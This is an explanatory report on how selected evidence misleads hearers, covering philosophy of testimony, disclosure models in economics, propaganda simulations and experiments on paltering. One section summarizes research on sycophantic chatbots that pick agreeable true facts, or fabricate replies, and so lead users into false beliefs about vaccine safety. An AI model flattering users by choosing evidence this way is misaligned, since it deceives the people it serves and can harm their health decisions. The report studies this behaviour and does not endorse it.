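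Both views are about statements, but the students also relied on the lecturer's choice of statements. A liberal could extend the default and say hearers may treat a speaker's examples as fair until something suggests otherwise. Grice's point that conversation depends on an assumption of cooperation supports this extension, and a student who demanded proof of fairness every time would learn very little. But default trust in statements has a safeguard, because a person who often says false things will probably say one that a hearer can check. Such checks may never expose a speaker who selects unfairly, since everything the speaker says can be true.

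The conservative's demand for reasons does not solve this problem by itself, because the obvious reasons for trusting a speaker support only the accuracy of what the speaker says. A student could look up all ten companies and find that the lecturer was right about each. She would then have an excellent reason to believe what the lecturer said about an eleventh, but no better reason than before to think the ten were typical. To get one, she would have to compare some of the lecturer's past examples with the pools they came from.

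Trusting a selection by default is easiest to defend when the selector knows the full body of evidence and has no stake in the conclusion. A patient can reasonably let her doctor decide which three side effects to mention, but she has less reason to let the drug's manufacturer decide.

### When silence is evidence

The students also hadn't heard of any failures, and took this as a sign that there were few. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011).

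People can often reasonably conclude that something has not happened because they have not heard about it. Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, gives the example of a sports fan who worries that her team will trade its star player. She has seen no news of a trade, so she can reasonably believe that there hasn't been one yet. But a friend of Goldberg's denied that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades because he thought he would have heard about it, when in fact it had fallen with relatively little news coverage.

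Silence is evidence that something didn't happen only if someone could have found out about it and would likely have reported it, and the report would have had time to reach the hearer. Sports reporters compete to announce a trade within minutes, so hearing nothing about a trade is evidence that it hasn't happened. A slow fall in poverty gives editors no particular day to run the story, so the friend could have read the newspapers every morning and missed it.

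When a source tends to leave out facts of a certain kind, a hearer can't infer from its silence that there are few of them. If the lecturer would have skipped the failures anyway, her silence about them is no evidence that there were few. The gambler's wife made this mistake when she took her husband's silence about his losses as evidence that he had few.

When a biased source doesn't mention something that would help its case, a hearer can learn from the omission. A salesman who knew that his average customer had halved her heating bill would say so. If he describes five households instead, he either doesn't know the average or thinks it wouldn't help him sell.

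### An insincere teacher and a sincere one

We usually trust a speaker if we think she is sincere and knows her subject. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged part of this with an imaginary teacher named Stella, whose story appears in full in Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission*.

In Lackey's example, Stella is a creationist who teaches fourth grade. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against creationism and that she believes it on faith. But she thinks teachers have a duty to present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and Lackey says they now know it, though Stella doesn't believe it herself.

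Lackey argues against the principle that a speaker cannot give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks. Paul Faulkner replies that somebody earlier in the chain, such as one of Stella's own teachers, had the knowledge, and that this is enough for the hearer to gain it. Carter and Nickel answer with a chain in which nobody has it. A devout physicist observes a particle whose existence counts against his religion, and two equally devout physicists repeat the experiment and approve his paper. None of the three believes the result. Stella teaches it, and her students seem to learn that the particle exists.

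Robert Audi worries instead that if Stella would teach whatever the school required, true or false, her word alone is not safe enough to give the children knowledge. If they also had reason to think that the school teaches only truths, their knowledge would not rest entirely on her testimony.

Stella may even count as lying to her class, since she doesn't believe what she tells them, but they still end up with an accurate picture of human origins. The lecturer who learned only ten success stories leaves her students with a false picture of price cuts, even though she believes everything she says.

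Audi's worry suggests explaining the difference by asking what each teacher would have said if the facts had been different. Stella follows the evidence, so she would have taught something else if it had pointed the other way. The lecturer would have described the same ten companies whether the other thirty had grown or gone bankrupt.

This lecturer is arguably not competent, because an expert on pricing should know how price cuts usually turn out. So competence must cover the pool as well as the individual examples. Even then, sincerity and competence are not enough. Suppose a lecturer knows about the thirty failures but leaves them out to keep her class awake. She sincerely believes each of her ten statements and knows the subject well, but her students would still be wrong to generalise from what she tells them.

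### Arguers who start from the conclusion

Some selectors decide on a conclusion before they look at the evidence. In the earlier essay *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A curious inquirer examines the signs on both boxes, then writes down how likely it is that the diamond is in box B. A clever arguer takes money from the owner of box B, writes "box B" at the bottom of a page, then fills in the reasons above it. Different signs would have changed the inquirer's answer but not the arguer's, so the arguer's conclusion shows only which owner paid him more.

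*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a hearer who cannot see the boxes and has only an arguer's word to go on. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave things out. He tells her that box B has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If she treats each sign as though she had found it herself, he can make her believe whatever he likes, provided there are enough signs to choose from. Yudkowsky's solution, as with the coin, is that she should ask how likely such an arguer would be to mention the stamp if the box were empty.

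The arguer's case still has some value as evidence. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, points out that it is hard to argue convincingly for many false claims, so a convincing argument is usually more likely if the claim is true. How much more likely depends on how many cases the arguer had to choose from. If forty companies cut their prices in a recession and a quarter of them succeeded, anyone could find ten successes. But if only twelve companies ever did so, ten successes would be impressive even if the arguer left out the other two.

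In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky says that the hearer's confidence in the arguer's conclusion should begin at one half, rise with each point he makes, and drop sharply when he says "Therefore...", because she then knows that he has nothing more to add. Another commenter replies that she can often tell sooner, since people seldom save their best arguments for last. A third points out that an arguer secretly working for the owner of box A could make a deliberately weak case for box B. So before she counts a weak case against its conclusion, she needs to know who hired the arguer.

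Yudkowsky also warns against using all this to dismiss unwelcome arguments. Someone annoyed by an argument probably knows the subject already, including the best points on her own side. Learning that her opponent selected his evidence gives her no reason to think there are points in her favour that she has not heard. The blue stamp is still evidence. But someone who is new to the question and has heard only one side should be wary.

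All of this is easier when the hearer knows the selection rule, as the contestant might if she had watched the show for years. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that handling filtered evidence with probabilities is also mathematically difficult. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, asked the more practical question of what filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply.

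### What a hearer can do

Often the easiest thing a student can do is ask, "How many companies tried this, and how did you pick these ten?" A lecturer who has been careless can answer in a sentence. One who hopes to mislead must tell the truth, dodge the question or lie, and a lie is easier to expose than an omission. A lecturer who learned only these ten examples will have to say that she doesn't know, and the student then knows to look for whoever compiled the list.

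A hearer can also look for someone who wants the opposite conclusion. Courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to bring up any piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, but he is less hopeful about questions with many. Opposing selectors can also give a false impression of balance. If a second lecturer describes ten companies that cut their prices and lost money, the students will have heard about ten successes and ten failures. They may conclude that price cuts work about half the time, when the real figure is one in four.

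A hearer who has access to all the evidence can take her own sample, and it need not be large. If a student draws three of the forty companies at random, she will find at least one failure about 99 times in 100. She should still check how the database selected those forty, because if it drops companies that go bankrupt, her sample will leave them out too.

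## Mathematical models of selected evidence

Mathematical models make it possible to calculate how much selected evidence is worth. They usually rely on a formula called Bayes' rule.

A hearer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to revise a belief when evidence comes in. She starts with the odds on one hypothesis against another and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is. Suppose an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, so the odds on red are 1 to 1. A ball drawn from the red urn is marked A 45% of the time, and a ball from the yellow urn 10% of the time. If the first ball drawn is marked A, the likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.10 = 4.5. The odds on red become 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%.

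The same rule applies to Yudkowsky's coin, which favours either heads or tails by two to one. The coin was flipped ten times, and the speaker reported three flips, all heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, the hearer knows only about three heads, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the chance that the coin favours heads is 8 in 9. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, which lowers the odds to 1 to 16 and the chance to 1 in 17.

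### The best ball out of ten

In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) added a selector to this kind of calculation. The selector is a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. He can report or hide each one but cannot misreport any, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law requires truth in advertising. The buyer has time to take in only K of them. Milgrom showed that this game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. The salesman always shows the K most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that every hidden item is no better than the worst one shown.

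*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) turned the model into a game with the red and yellow urns. The selector knows the urn's colour, draws N balls with replacement and shows the hearer up to K of them. The selector earns more when the hearer is more confident that the urn is red. Each ball is marked A, B, C or D. The probabilities of drawing these letters are 45%, 25%, 20% and 10% from a red urn, and 10%, 20%, 25% and 45% from a yellow urn.

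Suppose he draws ten balls and can show one. He will show an A whenever he has one, so the hearer needs to know how often ten draws include at least one A:

Red urn: 1 − 0.55¹⁰ = 0.997

Yellow urn: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ = 0.651

Probability of red, given that he shows an A: 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.651) = 0.605

The ball justified 82% confidence when it was the only one drawn, but now it justifies about 60%. With fifty draws, even a yellow urn almost always yields an A, so the hearer learns almost nothing.

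| Balls drawn | Chance of having an A to show, red urn | Same, yellow urn | Justified confidence in red | Confidence if she ignores selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65.1% | 60% | 82% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 82% |

A hearer who ignores selection treats every A as a single random draw, so her guess stays at 82% however many balls the selector has to choose from. When the urn is yellow, a selector with ten balls can mislead her about two times in three, and one with fifty can do it almost every time. Farina and colleagues' players fell between ignoring selection and fully accounting for it. After seeing one A, their average guess was 82% when the selector had one draw and 64% when the selector had fifty.

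Selection also changes how to interpret a middling item. A single B drawn at random is mild evidence for red and justifies a confidence of 0.25 / 0.45, or 56%. But if B is the best of ten balls, none of the ten was an A, which happens with a red urn only about once in 400 games. The hearer's confidence in red should then drop below 1%.

For this reason, a bigger pool can help a hearer who knows the selection rule. Farina and colleagues measure how much she learns by the correlation between the urn's colour and her guess. If the selector can show three balls, their model predicts a correlation of 0.70 when he draws three, 0.85 when he draws ten and 0.24 when he draws fifty. She therefore learns more from the best three of ten than from three unselected balls. But as the pool grows further, both urns yield at least three As nearly every time, and the correlation falls towards zero.

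### What the formula leaves out

This calculation uses only the probability that the hearer would see an A from each urn, which depends on the selection rule and not on what the selector wants. A man who hides nine balls to deceive her and a sorting machine that happens to push As to the front both leave her with a justified confidence of 60%. Similarly, a lecturer who inherited ten success stories gives her students the same evidence as one who picked those ten to mislead them.

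Motive still matters to the hearer, as a clue to the rule. Suppose she thinks the selector is equally likely to have picked one of his ten balls at random or to have shown the best of them. To find the chance that he would show her an A, she averages the two cases:

Red urn: (0.45 + 0.997) / 2 = 0.724

Yellow urn: (0.10 + 0.651) / 2 = 0.376

Probability of red: 0.724 / (0.724 + 0.376) = 0.66

The result is closer to 60% than to 82% because an A is evidence that the ball was selected. Averaged over the two urns, someone who shows his best ball shows an A 82% of the time, and someone who picks at random shows one 27.5% of the time. If the two were equally likely at first, seeing an A makes the odds about 3 to 1 that he chose his best ball.

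If she then learns that he earns a commission on red urns, she should move further towards 60%. If she learns instead that he has no stake, she should move towards 82%, but only to the extent that people with no stake tend to pick at random.

### Why selectors should reveal everything

Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in all N items and can tell when the salesman is withholding something. In every equilibrium of that game, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman, and economists call it *unraveling*.

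Suppose the selector has one ball and can either show it or keep quiet. The hearer at first treats silence as no news and stays at 50%. A selector with an A or a B will show it, since those justify 82% and 56% confidence. Silence then means he has a C or a D, so the hearer's confidence should fall to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70), or 30%. But a C justifies 44%, so a selector with a C now does better by showing it. Only a selector with a D has no reason to show it, so the hearer can infer from silence that he has a D.

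The argument fails if the hearer has room for only some of the evidence, as in the game with ten balls, or if she can't tell how much evidence the selector has. Milgrom suggested studying the second case by making N random and impossible to verify, though he did not pursue it. Suppose the selector has a ball only half the time and can't prove when he has none. If he hides a D and shows anything else, he will be silent 55% of the time with a red urn and 72.5% of the time with a yellow one. After silence, the hearer should therefore be 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.725), or 43%, confident that the urn is red. That is much better for him than the 18% she should have if he showed the D, and she can't tell whether he is hiding a D or has no ball.

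Unraveling also requires a suspicious listener. A seller with bad news gains by saying nothing if buyers don't hold silence against them. Farina and colleagues cite field studies that found companies withheld nutrition labels and restaurants withheld hygiene grades more often than the theory predicts.

Governments often respond by making disclosure compulsory, but this addresses hiding evidence, not selecting it. If the law required a selector with fifty balls to show exactly one, he would show the same A he would have shown without the law.

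### When rival selectors help

Lawyers and defenders of a free press often argue that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested this idea with a model in which all the information is verifiable. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the hearer reasons strategically and knows which facts are relevant and what the selectors want, because unraveling can then bring out the truth with just one selector. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, though she is better placed when the selectors' interests are sufficiently opposed.

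Opposed interests can help the hearer, as the urn example shows. Suppose that one selector wants her to believe red and another wants her to believe yellow, and that both can show her as many of the same ten balls as they like. The first shows every A and B, and the second shows every C and D. Together they show her the whole pool, so she can take each ball at face value and reach the right answer without knowing anything about either selector. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica state Milgrom and Roberts's condition more generally, as the requirement that at least one selector wants the truth known, whatever it is.

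Two competing companies that sell the same kind of insulation do not meet this condition. Each wants to expose the other's weaknesses, but neither wants customers to learn that this kind of insulation saves very little.

A limit on how much each side can show can keep a hearer from learning the truth even when the sides' interests are completely opposed. If each selector can show only one of the ten balls, the red side will usually show an A and the yellow side a D. This pair appears about 65% of the time with either urn, so a hearer who sees it should still give each urn a 50% chance, however well she understands the game. Seeing all ten balls would usually have been enough to identify the urn.

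### A propagandist who shares only genuine studies

In 1954 the American tobacco industry set up a research committee. It sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that stressed research favourable to cigarettes and questioned the rest. The industry also supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher who convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings were useful to cigarette makers because they pointed to a cause other than smoking.

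Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a model to test whether such a strategy could work without the industry's political donations or the popularity of smoking. In their example, an old medical treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, but at the start nobody knows whether the new one is better or worse. In each round, scientists who favour the new treatment try it on a number of patients, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no trials, begin sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse than the old one.

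He has plenty of studies to share if the studies are small. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, it will succeed with fewer than five of them in about 26% of studies. Twenty such studies per round would give him about five to share. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would come out against the new treatment.

In many of the simulations, the scientists all became at least 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. No scientist had done bad work or hidden a result. The policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one and when the studies were larger. Increasing the total number of scientists often made things worse, because the policy makers still listened to the same number and the propagandist had more misleading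 results to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues compare this to a tug of war. On average, the scientists' reports multiply a policy maker's confidence in the truth by a factor above one, and the propagandist's reports multiply it by a factor below one. When the product of the two factors is below one, each further round of debate pushes policy makers away from the truth, so a long scientific controversy helps the propagandist.

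Another version of the model has a propagandist who runs his own trials and publishes only the failures. He does best by making the trials as small as possible. If he has 1,000 patients, he can treat each as a separate study and report about 450 failures and no successes. But sharing other people's results is often more effective as well as cheaper, especially when many scientists are working on a hard problem.

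The policy makers in this model are easier to fool than they need to be because they treat the propagandist's studies as ordinary reports. This is selection neglect, although Weatherall and colleagues call the updating rational. Suppose a policy maker knew that twenty scientists had each tested the new treatment and that the propagandist forwards every unfavourable result. If the propagandist sent five reports, the policy maker could infer that the other fifteen results were not unfavourable. The policy makers may also count a study twice if a scientist and the propagandist both send it to them. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, particularly against policy makers who consulted many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. They left policy makers who allow for filtering to future work.

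Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who wants to be fair. The policy makers get all their information from him, and each round he gives them one result in favour of the new treatment and one against. They still approach the truth, but never faster than if he had picked two results at random, and often much more slowly, because his rule makes the side with weaker evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers add that university teachers can't show their students everything, so they must also use their own judgement to select, and may act as propagandists without knowing it. A later section follows such choices across generations of teachers.

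### A chatbot that picks agreeable facts

The selectors described so far favour one conclusion, or one balance between conclusions, whatever the hearer thinks. A sycophantic chatbot instead selects evidence based on what the user has just said. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such a chatbot in response to reports that long conversations with chatbots had left people confident in outlandish beliefs.

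In the main example, vaccines are safe, but a user is unsure and starts at 50% confidence that they are. In each round she states an opinion at random according to her belief, so if she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The bot then privately looks up two facts, perhaps a study that found no link with autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety if vaccines are safe, and a 2/5 chance if they are dangerous. The bot tells her one of the two facts, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

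An impartial bot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is the one that most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced. Chandra and colleagues compared a bot that may fabricate such a reply with a "factual" bot that must choose between the two true facts. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous. Sycophantic replies are selected only to agree with the user's last remark, not to produce this result.

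A *naive* user assumes that the bot is impartial. When it is, she almost never becomes 99% confident in the falsehood, though an unlucky run of facts can occasionally make her so. The fabricating bot misled more naive users as it became more sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it pushed each user towards the opinion she happened to voice first and misled half of them. The factual bot misled fewer users than the fabricating bot, but significantly more than an impartial bot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

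True facts can do this even when most of them favour safety, because the bot selects which ones the user hears. Suppose that every reply from the factual bot is sycophantic. When the user says vaccines are safe, at least one of the two facts agrees with her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). When she says they are dangerous, at least one agrees 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she is undecided, she voices each view equally often, and 60% of the facts she hears favour safety, just as with an impartial bot. But as she grows more doubtful, she voices doubts more often, and the bot finds facts to match. Once her confidence in safety falls below about 29%, most of the facts she hears count against it. Three facts in a row against safety at the start are enough to bring her below that level.

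Chandra and colleagues then modelled an *informed* user, who knows how the bot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and learns about the rate and about vaccines at the same time. If she knew that the bot always chose a true fact that agreed with her whenever it had one, she would multiply the odds of danger by 0.84 / 0.64, or 1.3, each time it agreed with her doubts, compared with 1.5 for a naive user. When the bot contradicted her doubts, she would know that both facts favoured safety and give the reply extra weight.

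Informed users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood much less often than naive ones, but some still did. With the fabricating bot, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. It fell at higher levels of sycophancy, because a bot that nearly always agrees is easy to recognise. The factual bot, which presented selected truths, misled informed users more often than the fabricating bot did, and the rate kept rising with sycophancy.

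Chandra and colleagues suggest that selection is harder to detect than fabrication, and the figures above support this. When a user voices doubts about vaccines, an impartial bot agrees 40% of the time, a fully sycophantic factual bot 64% and a fully sycophantic fabricating bot 100%. Because the factual bot still contradicts the user sometimes, the user has less reason to be suspicious of it.

### How often an informed user can go wrong

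The result for informed users is striking, but the effect is small. If a user's model of the bot is correct, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over her initial beliefs about how sycophantic the bot is. This limit was calculated for this report and does not appear in Chandra and colleagues' paper.

Take every possible conversation in which the user reaches 99% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, and stop each one at the moment she gets there. She started at even odds, so by then the likelihood ratio must be at least 99. In other words, each of these conversations is at least 99 times as likely to happen if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Adding them all up gives

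P(she reaches 99% | dangerous) ≥ 99 × P(she reaches 99% | safe)

The left-hand side is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1. The probability on the right, her chance of being misled when vaccines are safe, therefore cannot be more than 1/99, or about 1%.

Her own remarks don't affect the argument because she draws them from her current belief. After the same conversation, she is as likely to voice a doubt if vaccines are safe as if they are not. The limit holds for any number of rounds and any selection rule, including fabrication, if she is right about the rule.

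Naive users have no such protection from a sycophantic bot. Each fact multiplies a naive user's odds for danger or for safety by 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once she has heard twelve more facts for danger than for safety (1.5¹² is about 130). With an impartial bot and unlimited time, the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%. For the factual bot, a similar calculation that lets the chances change with her confidence gives about 6% when half the replies are sycophantic and 15% when all of them are. The average over all rates of sycophancy is about 7%, compared with at most 1% for informed users. The figures for naive users are also this report's own calculations, and they would be lower with a limit of 100 rounds.

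Knowing the selection rule removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues may well be right that selected truths are riskier than fabrications, since 10,000 runs are enough to detect differences of a few tenths of a percentage point. But both risks average 1% or less. They acknowledge that the remaining increase is small in some cases, but argue that small increases matter when a product has a billion users.

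Because the limit is an average, an informed user could face a higher risk from some bots if she faced a lower one from others. For example, she could face a 5% risk over at most about a fifth of the range of sycophancy rates. The limit also depends on how sure she has to be. If she has to be 90% sure, the limit by the same argument is 1 in 9, a risk that could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to cancel a vaccination.

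A correct model also requires detailed knowledge of the bot. The informed user knows how many facts the bot looks up, how strongly each one bears on the question and exactly how the bot chooses between them. A warning that chatbots flatter people does not provide this information. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect during their delusions that their chatbots were being sycophantic but continued to spiral.

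## Experiments with people who select evidence and people who read it

The models described so far assume that a selector shows whatever evidence helps him most, and that a hearer either ignores the fact that the evidence was selected or knows the rule used to select it. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions by having people play the two roles. Most selectors pick favorable evidence, but a minority refrain when doing so would deceive the hearer. Hearers are more suspicious when a selector has more evidence to choose from, but usually not suspicious enough.

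### Preferring a misleading truth to a lie

Ransom and colleagues gave 96 psychology students at the University of Leuven in Belgium the gambler's problem and six others like it. For each problem, the students chose from seven answers: the full truth, two lies, two misleading truths and two uninformative statements, such as "there were a lot of people gambling". They told the full truth 37% of the time and chose a misleading truth equally often. They gave an uninformative answer 15% of the time and lied 10% of the time.

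A student who picked answers at random would have told the truth about 14% of the time and chosen each of the other types about 29% of the time. So the students were honest more often than chance would predict, but when they deceived or dodged, about 60% of those answers were misleading truths. However, they were only imagining what they would say and had nothing to gain or lose.

Rogers and colleagues tested a similar choice with money at stake. They asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Some participants could admit to the breakdowns or lie and say there had never been any. Others could admit to them or palter, by saying that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. A random draw then decided whether they made the sale and earned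 a dollar, with a 30% chance if they told the truth, 60% if they paltered and 80% if they lied.

Lying paid the most, but 55% of the people who could lie did so, compared with 71% of those who could palter. Participants rated the palter as more ethical than the lie (4.1 versus 2.1 on a seven-point scale), and this difference statistically accounted for their greater willingness to palter.

*Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) reports three experiments on 3,615 people, all pre-registered, meaning that the researchers committed to their hypotheses in advance. In the paper's example, a manager knows that the board has already refused an employee's promotion. He could lie and say that the board is considering it favourably. He could also pretend not to know, change the subject, or offer a partial truth such as "promotions will be discussed at the next board meeting", which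 the employee will assume includes hers.

Alempaki and colleagues suggest four things people may dislike about deceiving someone: creating a false belief, saying something false, leading the other person into a bad decision, and looking dishonest. Telling a partial truth avoids the second entirely and may lessen the last two.

In one game, a selector profited if the hearer believed that the state of the world was "Red". When it was actually "Blue", the selector had to either say so or deceive the hearer in the one way that version of the game allowed, which was a lie, a partial truth or silence. Significantly fewer selectors deceived the hearer when they had to lie than when they could tell a partial truth or stay silent. In a second experiment, selectors knew that the hearer would later find out what they had done. The gap narrowed, so part of the appeal of evasion is that it is hard to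 prove. But selectors were still more willing to tell a partial truth than a lie.

They chose partial truths even though, if anything, they expected lies to be more persuasive. Lies were in fact the most persuasive, and partial truths came second, ahead of silence and feigned ignorance. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that hearers are naive and mostly believe whichever message points most clearly to an action.

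Cohen and Zultan's game with the blue and orange balls showed no clear preference of this kind, but these larger experiments deserve more weight on this point.

The preference for misleading over lying is not very strong, however, and a game can weaken it by making deception part of a player's role. In *To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011), one student played an informant, a former gang member who knew where the gang had buried its loot, and another played an investigator trying to draw the rectangle that contained it. Informants told to keep the investigator from finding the loot lied in 41% of their hints, compared with about 7% for informants told to help.

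The deceptive informants also used true hints to mislead. About 31% of their hints correctly identified places well outside the rectangle as having no buried money, compared with 10% of the helpful informants' hints. Such hints do little to help locate the rectangle. Investigators who heard more lies drew less accurate rectangles, but these distant hints had no clear effect.

### What a true hint gives away

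When someone misleads by selecting true statements, a suspicious hearer may use those statements to work out what he is hiding, a problem that a liar avoids. Ransom and colleagues studied this problem with a treasure hunt. A pirate and an explorer both see four maps, each showing a different region where the treasure might lie. Only the pirate knows which map is genuine. He must give the explorer a hint by marking a few places that really contain treasure.

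All participants played the pirate and chose from three hints. The helpful hint ruled out every map except the genuine one. The uninformative hint fitted all four maps and did not point to any of them. The misleading hint resembled the shape of a false map. In some rounds it fitted all four maps, but in others it ruled out one or two of them.

In the first experiment, 120 students played 30 rounds each. They chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps, and usually chose the uninformative one instead. Across all rounds, they chose the uninformative hint most often, unlike in the gambler's scenario. This makes sense, since ruling out even one of four maps tells the explorer a lot.

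Ransom and colleagues also expected pirates to mislead less often when the explorer had reason to be suspicious, because a suspicious explorer would not fall for the false suggestion but could still use the true information in the hint. They told the students that the hint would come from a random member of a six-person crew and that the explorer knew how many of the six were deceivers. This number varied from one to five, but it had no detectable effect on which hints the students chose.

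Perhaps the students did not notice the number or found it too much trouble to think about. Ransom and colleagues therefore stated the explorer's beliefs outright in a second experiment with 76 adults. Participants chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer expected a hint from a teammate than when she expected one from an opponent. So people do consider how suspicious a listener is, at least when they are told.

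Suspicion only partly helps the hearer. When the explorer expected a hint from an opponent, pirates mostly switched to the uninformative hint rather than the helpful one. Similarly, if a wife makes it clear that she doesn't trust her husband's gambling stories, he may stop telling her about the poker without necessarily telling her about the blackjack.

### How palterers and their targets judge it

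Rogers and colleagues also asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School about their own behaviour. About 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied that often. 32% considered themselves honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied. Nearly nine in ten said they paltered to get a better deal.

These figures need some caution because Francesca Gino, one of the study's five authors, was later accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who handled this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that she was involved in collecting data for the executive survey but not for any of the paper's other studies. The fourth does not know.

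One of those other studies measured how paltering affects its target. Eighty students each tried to sell land to a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing, and the buyer's company normally built houses. The seller asked whether the buyer planned to use the land commercially, which he did. Depending on the condition, the buyer admitted it, lied, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

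| Buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who thought the use would be commercial | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

Paltering worked almost as well as lying, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, they trusted the palterers and liars much less and were less willing to negotiate with them again.

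In a later online version with 155 participants, people who imagined being the target rated how unethical the act was at 4.3 out of 7 for the palter and 4.6 for the lie, again not a significant difference. Two further studies found that palterers judge their actions as more moral than their targets do. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to palterers focusing on their words, which were true, while targets focus on the false impression they were given. Participants in the last study judged palters more harshly when they answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered them.

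The sellers learned of the deception only because the researchers gave them an envelope containing the truth. Many targets would otherwise never have known, and a negotiator who thinks he is honest might palter for years without anyone correcting him.

### Selecting from a large pool

A palter about a used car involves one or two convenient facts. Farina and colleagues studied selection from much larger pools in an experiment with 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University. They used the game with red and yellow urns, in which selectors earn more when hearers are more confident that the urn is red. Selectors could show up to one ball or up to three, and they drew either exactly as many balls as they could show, or ten, or fifty. This made six versions of the game, and each student played only one.

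Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds but had a new partner every time. After each round, both players saw the urn's colour and all the balls the selector had drawn, as well as the balls he had shown. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, after the players had had time to learn the game.

When selectors had no spare balls, they often hid what they had. Those with one ball showed it 66% of the time, and those with three showed an average of 63% of them. In theory these figures should have been at least 78% and 73%, since only a selector with a D has nothing to lose by hiding it. Selectors with ten or fifty balls could almost always find something good to show, so they had little reason to hide any and showed between 95% and 100% of the number allowed.

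Farina and colleagues measured the quality of the evidence by giving each ball 4 points for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C and 1 for a D. They also gave 1 point to each ball that the selector could have shown but didn't. The table gives the average grade and, in brackets, the grade predicted for selectors who always show their best balls.

| Balls he can show | Pool of the same size | Pool of 10 | Pool of 50 |
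|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.31 (2.57) | 3.63 (3.83) | 3.61 (4.00) |
| Three | 2.27 (2.52) | 3.24 (3.52) | 3.54 (3.98) |

Someone who showed balls at random would average 2.50, so the selectors with larger pools were clearly choosing which balls to show. In all six versions, about a quarter of selectors followed the predicted strategy in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56% followed it in at least 12 of them. But the averages were all below the predictions, and in the one-ball game they did not rise when the pool grew from ten balls to fifty.

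This is partly because some selectors refused to take full advantage. Farina and colleagues used an algorithm to sort selectors into three groups by how they behaved with each urn. When selectors could show three balls out of fifty, 71% showed nearly the best they had, whatever the urn's colour. Another 17% did this only when the urn was red. When it was yellow, they held back their As and often showed their worst balls. With ten balls in the pool, these groups made up 58% and 9%. The remaining selectors fell in between or followed no clear pattern.

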